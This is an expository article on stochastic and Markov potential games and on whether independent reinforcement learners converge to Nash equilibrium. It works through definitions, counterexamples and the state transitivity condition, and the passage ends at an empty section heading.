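# Stochastic potential games and the convergence of independent learners to Nash equilibrium

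## Stochastic games, independent learners and potential functions

In a stochastic potential game, several players act at once in a shared environment that changes as they act. One function, shared by all players, gives the change in any player's immediate reward when that player alone changes its action. The concept combines two older ones. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 to model players whose actions affect the situation they will face next. Potential games are one-shot games with such a shared function, and Dov Monderer and Shapley first treated them systematically in 1996.

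Recent interest in combining stochastic games, independent learners and potential functions comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how several computer programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. Such programs are not generally guaranteed to settle into stable behaviour. In *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials*, Mguni, Wu and colleagues (2021) claimed that programs learning independently do reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, in stochastic potential games that satisfy one further condition. Earlier convergence proofs had mostly concerned team games, where all players receive the same reward, and zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss. A counterexample later refuted the theorem on which the claim rests. Explaining what went wrong and what remains true requires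 definitions of the game, the learners and the potential.

### Stochastic games

A stochastic game, or Markov game, consists of the following parts:

- players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A_i for each player i;
- a reward function R_i(s, a) for each player i, where a = (a_1, …, a_n) is the joint action;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the odds that the next state is s′ after joint action a in state s;
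- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1.

At each step, all players observe the state s, choose their actions simultaneously and receive their rewards. The game then moves to a new state with probabilities given by P. In the joint action a = (a_i, a_-i), a_i is player i's action and a_-i is the actions of all other players. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules, and one with a single state is a repeated one-shot game. Mguni and colleagues allow continuous states and actions, but finite sets are enough to illustrate the definitions.

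A policy π_i gives the probability π_i(a_i | s) that player i takes action a_i in state s. It is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Players could instead base their choices on the entire history of play, but Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, point out that a player loses nothing by using a memoryless policy as long as the others do the same. The others' fixed policies then become part of the environment, so player i faces an MDP, and every finite discounted MDP has an optimal memoryless policy.

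The value function of player i is its expected discounted sum of rewards when the game starts in state s and the players follow the joint policy π = (π_1, …, π_n):

V_i(s; π) = E[ R_i(s_0, a_0) + γ R_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² R_i(s_2, a_2) + … | s_0 = s ]

The expectation covers the random moves of the environment and the random choices of the players. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its size. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the game ends after any given step. The value satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

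V_i(s; π) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′; π) ]

Here π(a | s) is the product of the players' individual probabilities, since they randomise independently. In the equation, a player's policy affects its value by changing both the current reward and which states come next.

A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if

V_i(s; π_i, π_-i) ≥ V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i)

for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy π_i′. In words, no player can raise its own value from any starting state by changing only its own policy. If the inequality holds only up to a small error ε, the joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, use the name "Nash policy" for the same thing, and Mguni and colleagues write of a "Markov perfect equilibrium".

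Every finite discounted stochastic game has at least one such equilibrium, although the players may have to randomise. As Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang recount in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games in 1953, and Fink and Takahashi extended the result to any number of players and any rewards in 1964. The existence theorem for one-shot games does not cover this case because it assumes finitely many strategies, and a game without end has infinitely many. Although an equilibrium always exists, finding one is computationally hard in general.

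For example, suppose two boats share a fishing ground whose stock is either high or low. While the stock is high, a boat earns 3 from a light catch and 4 from a heavy one, whatever the other boat does. A single heavy catch by either boat makes the stock low permanently, and each boat then earns 1 per step. Let γ be 0.9. If both boats always fish lightly, each has a value of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 in the high state. A boat that switches to heavy fishing earns 4 at once and 1 at every later step, which is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so light fishing by both boats is a Nash equilibrium. Heavy fishing by both boats is also a Nash equilibrium, because each boat has a value of 13 and would get only 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 by switching to light fishing. If γ were below 1/3, light fishing by both boats would no longer be an equilibrium, because the loss of later earnings would not outweigh the immediate gain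 from a heavy catch.

### Independent learners

The players in the fishery example know the rules, but a learner usually does not and has to find a good policy from experience. How much it can observe therefore matters a great deal.

An independent learner, in the strict sense of Yongacoglu and colleagues, can use only its record of states, its own actions and its own rewards. It never sees the other players' actions, even afterwards, and has no access to their rewards, policies or messages. It also doesn't know the reward functions or transition probabilities in advance. A joint-action learner, by contrast, sees every player's action after each step. Several well-known methods for stochastic games, such as Minimax-Q and Nash-Q, need this extra information.

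Control theorists call learners under the same restriction "payoff-based", and game theorists call them "radically uncoupled". Ozdaglar and colleagues note that players under this rule may not even know that an opponent exists. Recent work still uses the rule, sometimes in a tighter form. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), each player has a private state that only its own actions influence, and it observes only that state, its own actions and its own rewards. Its reward still depends on every player's state and actions, including those it cannot observe.

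The simplest way to build independent learners is to have each player run its own copy of an algorithm designed for one decision-maker, and the standard choice is Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a_i) of the long-run return from taking action a_i in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves this estimate a fraction of the way towards r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. For a single learner in a finite MDP, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the correct values, provided the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate.

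The proof also relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook: the rewards and transition probabilities of the MDP stay the same throughout. When several players learn together, they do not. From player i's side, the effective reward and the effective transition probabilities are averages over the other players' choices:

r_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_-i(a_-i | s) R_i(s, a_i, a_-i)

p_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π_-i(a_-i | s) P(s′ | s, a_i, a_-i)

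Both sums run over the other players' joint actions a_-i. If the other players keep their policies fixed, r_i and p_i do not change over time, so player i faces an ordinary MDP and the single-learner guarantee applies. If the others are learning, π_-i changes over time, and so do r_i and p_i, which is the non-stationarity problem. Ding (2026) similarly notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the environment does not respond strategically to the learner in the single-agent case, whereas other decision-makers replace part of the environment in the multi-agent case.

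In the fishery, the shift is large enough to reverse the best policy. Suppose boat 2 fishes lightly with probability q at each step. If boat 1 also fishes lightly, the stock stays high with probability q, and always fishing lightly has a value of (12 − 9q) / (1 − 0.9q). Heavy fishing has a value of 13 for every q. Light fishing is therefore better when q is above 10/27, or about 0.37. For example, it is worth about 20.5 at q = 0.9 and about 12.7 at q = 0.3. A boat that learned to fish lightly beside a cautious partner has the wrong policy once q falls below this threshold, although the rules of the fishery have not changed. When that boat changes its policy, it changes the partner's problem in turn.

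In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) treat this "moving target" as the feature that sets multi-agent learning apart. They sort the possible responses into five groups of increasing sophistication: ignore the problem, forget old experience, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, and reason about how the opponent reasons. Unmodified Q-learning belongs to the first group. In early experiments with it, Tan (1993) and Claus and Boutilier (1998) both reported play that failed to converge, and Mguni and colleagues write that independent learners "often fail to learn".

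Lack of information only partly explains why independent learners can fail to converge. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, players repeat a one-shot game and observe all past actions, so they have much more information than independent learners. Each player assumes that the others choose at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from past frequencies and plays a best response. The players' beliefs converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games with identical payoffs, but Shapley constructed a game in 1964 in which they never do. Convergence therefore depends on how the players' payoffs relate to one another, even when players observe every action. Potential games are attractive because they keep much of the good behaviour of identical-payoff games while allowing the players' payoffs to differ.

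### Potential functions in one-shot games

In a one-shot game each player i picks an action a_i once and receives a payoff u_i(a). A potential function, or potential, is a single function φ of the joint action such that

u_i(a_i, a_-i) − u_i(a_i′, a_-i) = φ(a_i, a_-i) − φ(a_i′, a_-i)

for every player i, every pair of actions a_i and a_i′, and every choice a_-i by the others. Whenever one player alone changes its action, the change in φ equals the change in that player's payoff. The function φ has no player index: the same φ has to work for all of them. A game with a potential is a potential game. In a stochastic game, the idea can apply either to the rewards in each state or to the value functions over whole policies, and the one-shot case is the foundation for both.

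An equivalent form is often easier to use. A potential exists exactly when every player's payoff splits as

u_i(a) = φ(a) + F_i(a_-i)

where F_i, the dummy term, depends on the other players' actions and not on player i's own. To prove one direction, assume the split. When player i switches from a_i to a_i′ and the others stay put, F_i is the same before and after, so it cancels from the difference and only the change in φ remains. For the other direction, assume a potential φ and define F_i as u_i − φ. By the definition of a potential, u_i and φ change by the same amount when player i switches, so their difference does not change. It can therefore depend only on a_-i.

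In a potential game, every player's payoff is the sum of a common payoff φ and a dummy term that the player cannot influence. The dummy terms therefore don't affect which action is best, and removing them gives a team game in which everyone receives φ and has the same best responses as in the original. Fictitious play depends on payoffs only through best responses, so its convergence in identical-payoff games carries over to finite potential games. The potential is unique up to a constant, because one can get from any joint action to any other by changing one player's action at a time, and at each step the change in that player's payoff equals the change in φ.

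Any joint action that maximises the potential φ is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. If a player could gain by deviating alone, φ would rise by the amount of the gain, which is impossible at a maximum. Since a finite game has finitely many joint actions, φ has a maximum, so every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium. Ding concludes more generally that a potential turns a strategic problem into an optimisation problem.

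The second consequence is that players can reach a Nash equilibrium by revising their actions one at a time, provided each revision strictly raises the payoff of the player who makes it. Each revision raises φ by as much as it raises that player's payoff, so no joint action can occur twice. Because there are finitely many joint actions, the process must stop, and it can stop only where no player can improve alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. If every revision gains at least δ, the number of revisions is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of φ, divided by δ. The equilibrium reached may not maximize φ, since moving to a joint action with a higher φ may require two players to change their actions together.

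The oldest well-known examples come from traffic. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, described what are now congestion games and proved that each of them has at least one pure equilibrium. Players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and the delay d_r(k) on resource r depends only on the number k of players who use it. A potential for such a game is

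φ(a) = − Σ_r [ d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(k_r) ]

where k_r is the number of players on resource r. A driver who leaves road r saves the delay d_r(k_r), and on joining road r′ incurs the delay d_r′(k_r′ + 1). The first of these terms drops out of the sum and the second enters it, so φ changes by exactly the driver's own gain. Monderer and Shapley later showed that the connection runs the other way too, in that every finite potential game has the same structure as some congestion game.

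Suppose two drivers each choose between two identical roads, north and south. A driver's delay is 1 alone on a road and 2 on a shared one. The potential φ is −3 if both drivers use the same road and −2 if they use different ones. Both start on the north road. If one driver switches, its delay falls from 2 to 1, φ rises from −3 to −2, and the drivers are at an equilibrium. But if both switch at the same moment because the south road is empty, they share that road instead, φ is still −3, and the same reasoning may send them both back. The guarantee above covers players who move in turn, whereas independent learners usually all update at once, and a potential alone does not prevent this overshooting. Convergence proofs for simultaneous learners need a further condition, such as small steps.

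### The closed-path test

The definition of a potential game requires a function φ but gives no method for checking whether one exists. Monderer and Shapley supplied a test that uses only the payoffs. A closed path is a sequence of joint actions that ends where it started, with one player changing action at each step. The game has a potential if and only if, around every closed path, the payoff changes of the players who move sum to zero.

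If a potential φ exists, each mover's gain is the change in φ, and these changes cancel around a closed path. Conversely, suppose the gains sum to zero around every closed path. Fix a reference joint action, let φ be 0 there, and define φ at any other joint action as the sum of the movers' gains along some path from the reference point. Any two paths to the same joint action give the same sum, because one followed by the reverse of the other is a closed path, so φ is well defined. Adding a step by player i to a path adds player i's gain to φ, so φ is a potential. It is enough to check closed paths of four steps, in which two players switch actions one after the other and then switch back in the same order.

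Matching pennies fails the test. Each of two players shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Starting from both coins on heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, player 1 gains 2 by switching to tails, player 2 gains 2 by returning to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by returning to heads. The game is back at its starting point and the gains sum to 8 rather than 0, so no potential exists. The players can repeat this cycle forever, improving at every step, which a potential would rule out.

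*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a second test for whether a game is a potential game. Any game with p players splits into 2^p component games, one for each set of "active" players, and only the active players' choices affect payoffs in that component. The original game is a potential game if and only if all the active players in each component have identical payoff functions. The sum of these shared functions is then a potential. With two players, the condition matters only in the component where both are active, so the part of the payoff that depends jointly on their choices must be the same for both. The components where active players' payoffs differ show why a game fails the test. Matching pennies fails because each player's whole payoff is this joint part, and it has opposite signs for the two players.

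### The prisoner's dilemma as a potential game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

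This game passes the closed-path test. The path starts at CC, where the first letter is player 1's action. Player 1 switches to D and gains 2, from 3 to 5. Player 2 switches to D and gains 1, from 0 to 1. Player 1 then goes back to C and loses 1, and player 2 goes back to C and loses 2. The changes sum to zero, and since this is the only four-step closed path in a game with two players and two actions each, a potential exists.

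To construct the potential φ, we set φ(CC) = 0. When one player switches to D, that player's payoff rises by 2, so φ(CD) = φ(DC) = 2. When the second player also switches, the second player's payoff rises by 1, so φ(DD) = 3. Subtracting φ from each player's payoff leaves the dummy terms, which depend only on the other player's action. For player 1, this gives 3 − 0 = 3 at CC and 5 − 2 = 3 at DC, where player 2 cooperates, and 0 − 2 = −2 at CD and 1 − 3 = −2 at DD, where player 2 defects. So F_i(C) = 3 and F_i(D) = −2, where the letter in parentheses is the other player's action.

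| Joint action | Payoffs | φ | Dummy terms | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| CD | 0, 5 | 2 | −2, 3 | 5 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 2 | 3, −2 | 5 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 3 | −2, −2 | 2 |

Sandholm's decomposition gives the same answer. The part of the payoff that depends on both choices jointly is −1/4 when the actions match and +1/4 when they differ. This part is the same for both players, so adding the effect of each player's own choice on its own payoff yields a potential, with values −1.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25 for the four joint actions. Each is 1.75 less than the corresponding value in the table.

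The maximum of φ is at mutual defection, the joint action with the lowest total payoff, so players who climb φ step by step in this game finish there. As φ rises from 0 to 2 to 3, the total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2. The total falls because of the dummy terms. When player 1 defects, φ rises by player 1's own gain, but player 2's dummy term falls from 3 to −2. If player 2 is cooperating, player 2's payoff changes by 2 − 5 = −3, from 3 to 0. The potential includes a player's effect on its own payoff but leaves out most of its effect on others, so it measures individual incentives but does not measure welfare.

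## Potential in each state and potential over whole policies

Researchers use similar names for two kinds of potential in stochastic games, one defined on the rewards in each state and the other on the values of whole policies. A game can have one kind without the other.

### Two definitions

Mguni and colleagues place the potential in the rewards. In their definition, a stochastic game is a stochastic potential game (SPG) if it has a function φ(s, a) with

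φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′) = R_i(s, a) − R_i(s, a′)

for every player i, every state s and every two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in player i's action. This is the one-shot definition applied in each state separately. Rewards therefore split as before, R_i(s, a) = φ(s, a) + F_i(s, a_-i), except that the dummy term F_i may now differ from state to state.

Leonardos and colleagues place the potential in the values. A stochastic game is a Markov potential game (MPG) if, for each starting state s, a function Φ_s(π) of the joint policy exists such that

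V_i(s; π_i, π_-i) − V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i) = Φ_s(π_i, π_-i) − Φ_s(π_i′, π_-i)

for every player i and all policies. From any given starting state, an MPG is thus a one-shot potential game in which an "action" is an entire policy and the payoff is the value. The same algebra gives V_i(s; π) = Φ_s(π) + U_i(s; π_-i), where player i's policy has no influence on U_i.

| | SPG | MPG |
|---|---|---|
| Shared function | φ(s, a) | Φ_s(π) |
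| Payoff it tracks | immediate reward R_i(s, a) | value V_i(s; π) |
| What the player changes | one action in one state | its whole policy |
| What the condition depends on | rewards | rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor |

A potential in each state is much easier to check for than a potential over whole policies. In a game with two players, ten states and two actions per player in each state, checking one closed path of four steps in each state is enough to determine whether the game is an SPG. But each player has 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies, so there are over a million deterministic joint policies and a continuum of randomised ones. Finding the values for just one joint policy means solving ten linear equations per player that include the transition probabilities.

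### Where the definitions came from

Early work on potential games with changing states mostly studied open-loop play, in which each player fixes a sequence of actions in advance. Such a plan works poorly when transitions are random. Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo (2018), in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games*, studied policies that respond to the state. They defined a Markov potential game (MPG) by a function whose expected discounted sum changes by the same amount as a player's value when that player alone changes policy.

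A potential is harder to obtain when players' policies depend on the state. Under open-loop play, player i cannot alter what the others do later, but when the others react to the state, player i can change their future actions by changing the state. This includes the actions in player i's own dummy term. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues point out that a game can therefore have a potential under open-loop play but not when players react to the state.

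Their main example is a set of radio transmitters that share a channel and run on batteries. Transmitter i chooses a power a_i, has battery level x_i and channel strength h_i, and receives the reward

log(1 + h_i a_i / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} h_j a_j)) + α x_i

where α sets the importance of saving the battery. The logarithm equals log(1 + Σ_j h_j a_j) − log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} h_j a_j), and only the part being subtracted leaves out player i. The reward is therefore the common function

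φ = log(1 + Σ_j h_j a_j) + α Σ_j x_j

minus terms that involve only the other transmitters' powers and batteries. Each battery drains only through its owner's transmissions, and each policy depends only on its owner's battery, so player i has no influence on those terms at any later step. If the transmitters could observe one another's batteries, player i could run down its own to change how the others transmit, and the argument would fail.

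Valcarcel Macua and colleagues trained a neural network policy to maximise the discounted sum of φ in a game with four transmitters. It reached 32.34, about 97% of the 33.19 reached by a benchmark solver that was given the full game. Their theorem also covers games in which all players receive the same reward, whatever the policies depend on, so their introduction to it is too strong in claiming that a game of this kind is an MPG if and only if the players' policies depend on separate components of the state.

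In *Stochastic Potential Games*, Mguni (2020) objected to this separation of the state because it stops players from responding to one another's situation. He moved the condition from values to rewards and argued that the potential for values would then follow. Mguni and colleagues used the same definition in 2021. In *Gradient Play in Stochastic Games*, Zhang, Ren and Li (2021) kept the condition on values in the form Valcarcel Macua and colleagues had used, where the potential is the discounted sum of some φ(s, a). Leonardos and colleagues allowed the potential to be any function of the joint policy, so a game that meets the condition of Zhang, Ren and Li also meets theirs.

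### A potential in every state is not enough

Leonardos and colleagues use a small game to show that an SPG need not be an MPG. The game has two states, 0 and 1, and two players, A and B, who each choose action 0 or 1. Whatever the players do, A receives 2 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, while B receives nothing in state 0 and 2 in state 1. The state changes if exactly one player chooses action 1, and otherwise stays the same. Actions never affect immediate rewards, so φ = 0 is a potential in both states.

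The players still compete because they want to be in opposite states. If B's policy is deterministic, A can always choose the action that leads to state 0, so every best response does that. Likewise, if A's policy is deterministic, every best response of B leads to state 1. The next state cannot be both 0 and 1, so no deterministic equilibrium exists.

The game also fails the closed-path test when the test is applied to policies instead of actions. Suppose that γ is 0.9, play starts in state 0, and each player takes the same action in both states. If both always choose 0, the state never changes, and the values are 20 for A and 0 for B. If B switches to action 1, the state alternates, and B's value rises to about 9.5. A then gains about 9.5 by also switching to action 1, which keeps the game in state 0. B gains the same amount by switching back to action 0, and then so does A. Both players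 are now back at their starting policies, and their gains sum to about 37.9. In an MPG, they would sum to 0. The players are in effect playing matching pennies with policies. They have an equilibrium in which both choose each action with probability 1/2, since neither can then influence the next state.

Mguni remarks at one point that a potential in each stage is enough for the potential to carry over to values. This game is a counterexample. But his list of assumptions includes state transitivity, which the game violates because moving from state 0 to state 1 lowers A's reward and raises B's.

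### When players control how long the game lasts

The failure can also occur when the players' interests are not opposed. In another game from Leonardos and colleagues, A and B play a version of the battle of the sexes, a one-shot game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. If both choose action 0, they stay in the same state and play again. After any other joint action, they move to a final state where all rewards are 0.

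| Actions of A, B | Rewards of A, B | φ | Dummy terms of A, B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5, 2 | 4 | 1, −2 | same |
| 0, 1 | −1, −2 | 0 | −1, −2 | final |
| 1, 0 | −5, −4 | −6 | 1, 2 | final |
| 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 2 | −1, 2 | final |

Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B choose action 0. The game continues with probability pq, so the value of player i in the first state satisfies

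V_i = φ(p, q) + F_i + γpq V_i

where φ(p, q) is the expected potential and F_i the expected dummy term, equal to 2q − 1 for A and 2 − 4p for B. Solving for V_i gives

V_i = φ(p, q) / (1 − γpq) + F_i / (1 − γpq)

The first fraction is the same for both players and could serve as a potential. The second would have to be independent of player i's own policy, but for A it equals (2q − 1) / (1 − γpq), which changes with p. The factor 1 / (1 − γpq) is the expected discounted number of steps before the game ends. Player A cannot affect the size of its dummy term in any one step, but A's policy affects how many times A receives it.

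No other function works as the potential either, because the players' changes in value around a closed path of policy switches would then have to sum to 0. With γ = 0.9, the values are 50 for A and 20 for B if both always choose 0. A switches to action 1 and its value falls by 55, to −5. B then switches to action 1 and gains 8, A switches back and loses 2, and B switches back and gains 22. The changes sum to −27. With γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, they would be −10, 8, −2 and 4, which sum to 0.

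### A zero-sum state inside a Markov potential game

An MPG need not be an SPG either. Leonardos and colleagues give an example of such an MPG built on matching pennies, which has no potential. After each round, the players pass through an intermediate state where they have no choice to make, and each receives the other's previous reward multiplied by 1/γ. Discounting cancels this factor, so a player who won 1 then loses a discounted value of 1. The two steps together are worth 0 to both players, however they played.

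The game next enters a state whose rewards do have a potential φ. From there it returns to matching pennies with a fixed probability p_0 and otherwise stays. Because a return trip adds no reward and only delays what follows by two steps, the value of player i in this state satisfies

V_i = R_i + γ(1 − p_0) V_i + γ³ p_0 V_i

where R_i is its expected reward there. Hence V_i = c R_i, with c = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p_0) − γ³ p_0). For γ = 0.9 and p_0 = 0.5, c is about 5.4. The multiplier is the same for both players and no policy changes it, so cφ is a potential for their values. From the matching pennies state, all values are γ² times as large, and so is the potential.

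The payments that undo each round are contrived, but the game settles the logical question. It also shows that an MPG does not need separate state components, since both players here see the entire state. It matters that p_0 is fixed. If it depended on the players' actions, c would vary with their policies, and the problem from the battle of the sexes could arise again.

### Weighted and ordinal potentials

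The battle of the sexes game has no exact potential, yet its players want to coordinate, and each one's best choice is easy to read off φ. Leonardos and colleagues therefore consider two weaker definitions. In a weighted MPG, each player i has a positive constant w_i such that

Φ_s(π_i, π_-i) − Φ_s(π_i′, π_-i) = w_i [ V_i(s; π_i, π_-i) − V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i) ]

An MPG is a weighted MPG in which every weight is 1. Other weights can correct for differences in units. If two players share all earnings equally but one counts in euros and the other in cents, the weights are 1 and 1/100. An ordinal MPG requires only that a change in one player's policy raises Φ_s if and only if it raises that player's value. Every weighted MPG is also an ordinal one.

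The battle of the sexes game is an ordinal MPG with φ itself as the potential. Differentiating A's value with respect to its own probability p gives

∂V_A/∂p = (6q − 1)(2 − γq) / (1 − γpq)²

while ∂φ/∂p = 2(6q − 1). Since 2 − γq is positive, the two always have the same sign. For B the same calculation gives (6p − 4)(2 − γp) / (1 − γpq)² against 2(6p − 4).

This game has no weighted potential either, because the weights would have to satisfy two conflicting conditions. On the closed path above, A's changes sum to −57 and B's to 30, so w_A must be about 0.53 times w_B. For small changes near the joint policy in which both always choose action 1, w_A must be about 1.21 times w_B.

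An ordinal potential still identifies which changes help a player, but not by how much. This matters for learning speed: for ordinal MPGs, Leonardos and colleagues show that their learning method eventually converges, but they don't bound the time it takes.

### Why every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium

Some stochastic games have no deterministic equilibrium, such as the one where A and B want opposite states, but every MPG has at least one. Leonardos and colleagues prove this by starting from a joint policy that maximises the potential and removing the randomness one player at a time.

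Averaging Φ_s and V_i over the states with equal weights covers all starting states at once. When one player changes its policy, the averaged potential still changes by the same amount as that player's averaged value. The averaged potential is continuous, because any change in the joint policy can be made one player at a time, and each step changes the potential by the change in that player's averaged value, which is continuous. The set of joint policies is closed and bounded, so the averaged potential has a maximum at some joint policy π*.

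At π*, no player can raise its average value by changing only its own policy. When the others' policies are fixed, player i faces an MDP in which a single policy is optimal from every state. If player i could do better from any state, switching to this optimal policy would raise its average value, which is impossible. So π* is a Nash equilibrium.

If player i randomises in π*, its MDP also has a deterministic optimal policy. Replacing π*_i with that policy does not change player i's value, since π*_i was already optimal, so the potential stays at its maximum. The new joint policy is therefore also an equilibrium, with one fewer player randomising. The other players' values may change, but this does not affect the argument. After at most n replacements, nobody randomises. The same proof works for weighted MPGs.

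Zhang, Ren and Li give a shorter argument, which uses the narrower form of the potential as a discounted sum of φ. In what they call the dual MDP, a central controller chooses the joint action in every state and receives φ as its reward. This MDP has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed joint action to each state. Independent players can carry out this policy by each playing their own part of the joint action, because there are no random choices to coordinate. The policy maximises the potential over all policies, so it is a deterministic equilibrium.

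### Conditions on rewards and conditions on values

The MPG condition implies these results directly, but using them requires knowing that the condition holds. Zhang, Ren and Li describe it as "rather strong and difficult to verify" for general stochastic games. This is Mguni and colleagues' main objection to value-based definitions, which in their view assume the property that one would like to derive from the structure of the game.

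A condition on rewards can be checked state by state without knowing the transition probabilities. For example, the designer of a routing system can write down each driver's reward on each road and check for a potential in each state before choosing a learning algorithm. A learner can also test the condition on rewards it has estimated from experience.

Because the SPG condition does not depend on transitions, it is too weak on its own to guarantee an MPG. In the battle of the sexes game, a potential for values exists if the state never changes but not if the players' actions decide whether play continues, although the rewards in the first state are the same in both cases. Any condition that guarantees an MPG must therefore also limit either how actions move the state or how the dummy terms vary across states. Leonardos and colleagues give two such conditions: either transitions do not depend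 on actions, or no player can influence the discounted sum of the dummy terms through its own policy. Mguni and colleagues instead add state transitivity, which compares rewards across states and, like the SPG condition, does not refer to transitions.

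## State transitivity and the claim that values inherit the potential

Having a potential in every state does not determine how φ compares between states. If φ(s, a) is a stage-wise potential, so is φ(s, a) + c(s) for any function c of the state, because c(s) cancels when one player changes its action and the state stays the same. In the game where A and B want to be in opposite states, φ = 0 is a potential, and so is the function that equals 2 in state 0 and 0 in state 1. A single decision-maker with the first function as its reward would be indifferent between states, but one with the second would always head for state 0. Finding an equilibrium by maximising a discounted sum of φ therefore requires a rule for choosing among these potentials, which state transitivity provides.

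### The condition and the reward split

Mguni and colleagues call a game state transitive if

R_i(s, a) − R_i(s′, a) = φ(s, a) − φ(s′, a)

for every player i, every pair of states s and s′, and every joint action a. The stage-wise condition keeps the state fixed and lets one player change its action. State transitivity keeps all the actions fixed and changes the state. The idea is that a change of state is worth the same to everyone. If moving from s′ to s adds 2 to one player's reward under some joint action, it must add 2 to every other player's reward under that joint action.

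Together, the two conditions restrict the form of the rewards, as Mguni showed in the 2020 preprint. The stage-wise condition already keeps player i's own action out of its dummy term F_i = R_i − φ. Rearranging the state transitivity condition gives

R_i(s, a) − φ(s, a) = R_i(s′, a) − φ(s′, a)

so F_i does not depend on the state either. Only the other players' actions remain, and the rewards split as

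R_i(s, a) = φ(s, a) + F_i(a_-i)

Conversely, any rewards of this form satisfy both conditions, because F_i cancels from both differences. In a general stochastic potential game (SPG), the dummy term is F_i(s, a_-i), and state transitivity removes its dependence on s.

The split also leads to a test that doesn't require knowing φ. Subtracting one player's reward from another's gives

R_i(s, a) − R_j(s, a) = F_i(a_-i) − F_j(a_-j)

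and the right-hand side contains no state. Under any fixed joint action, the gap between two players' rewards must therefore be the same in every state. An SPG that passes this test always has a φ that satisfies both conditions. If the gaps never change, a change of state alters all the players' dummy terms by the same amount. Player i's dummy term does not depend on player i's action, so this common amount cannot depend on anyone's action. It depends only on the two states, and moving it from the dummy terms into φ leaves dummy terms without a state.

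### Which games are state transitive

Team games satisfy state transitivity because the difference between any two players' rewards is always 0. A game in which players face the same prisoner's dilemma in every state, with a shared bonus g(s) added to both payoffs, also satisfies it. The bonus is part of φ, and the dummy terms are the same as in the one-shot game.

The game where A and B want opposite states violates state transitivity. More generally, the condition rules out games whose rewards directly encourage players to prefer different states. In the preprint, Mguni explains the condition as meaning that a player who misses its goal state by some distance loses as much as another player who misses its own goal by the same distance. This does not match the formula. Suppose two players on a line have goals at 0 and 1, and each player's reward is minus its distance from its goal. Moving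 from 0 to 1 lowers one player's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 1, but state transitivity requires both rewards to change by the same amount.

A symmetric stochastic game need not be state transitive, although Mguni and colleagues list such games among their classic examples of state transitivity. In the fishery with two boats, a boat that fishes heavily earns 1 more than one that fishes lightly when the stock is high, but both earn the same when it is low. The game has a stage-wise potential, the sum of the two rewards, but it is not state transitive.

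Their main worked example fails too. In Coordination Navigation, players move towards a common target x* and try not to collide. The state consists of all their positions, and, apart from an overall factor of 1/2, player i's reward is

K_i − α‖x_i − x*‖² − β Σ_{j≠i} 1/√(‖x_i − x_j‖² + ε) − cost(a_i)

where K_i, α, β and ε are constants. Mguni and colleagues write that state transitivity "can be readily verified" here. With two players, the collision penalty is the same for both and cancels from the gap between their rewards. The distances to the target do not cancel. If player 1 is 3 units from the target instead of 1, and the actions and player 2's distance stay the same, player 1's reward falls by 8α relative to player 2's. The game does have a stage-wise potential, because actions affect immediate rewards only through each player's own cost.

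Mguni and colleagues present state transitivity as weaker than the two conditions of Leonardos and colleagues. They reasonably object to the condition that transitions do not depend on actions, since it leaves players nothing to plan for. The other condition restricts only a player's influence over the discounted sum of its dummy terms, but they read it as a ban on dummy terms that depend on the state and call it a special case of state transitivity. The battery-powered transmitters satisfy this condition when each one responds only to its own battery, although their dummy terms depend on the other transmitters' batteries. This example is not state transitive, because the gap between two transmitters' rewards includes the difference between their battery levels.

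*Markov Population Potential Game* (Liu, Zhang and Yao, 2026), a study of traffic with very many travellers, still lists state transitivity among the sufficient conditions for a potential, and calls it restrictive and difficult to verify in practice. The examples above support the claim that it is restrictive. When the reward functions are known, however, it is easy to check by comparing gaps between rewards.

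### Dividing rewards by a function of the state

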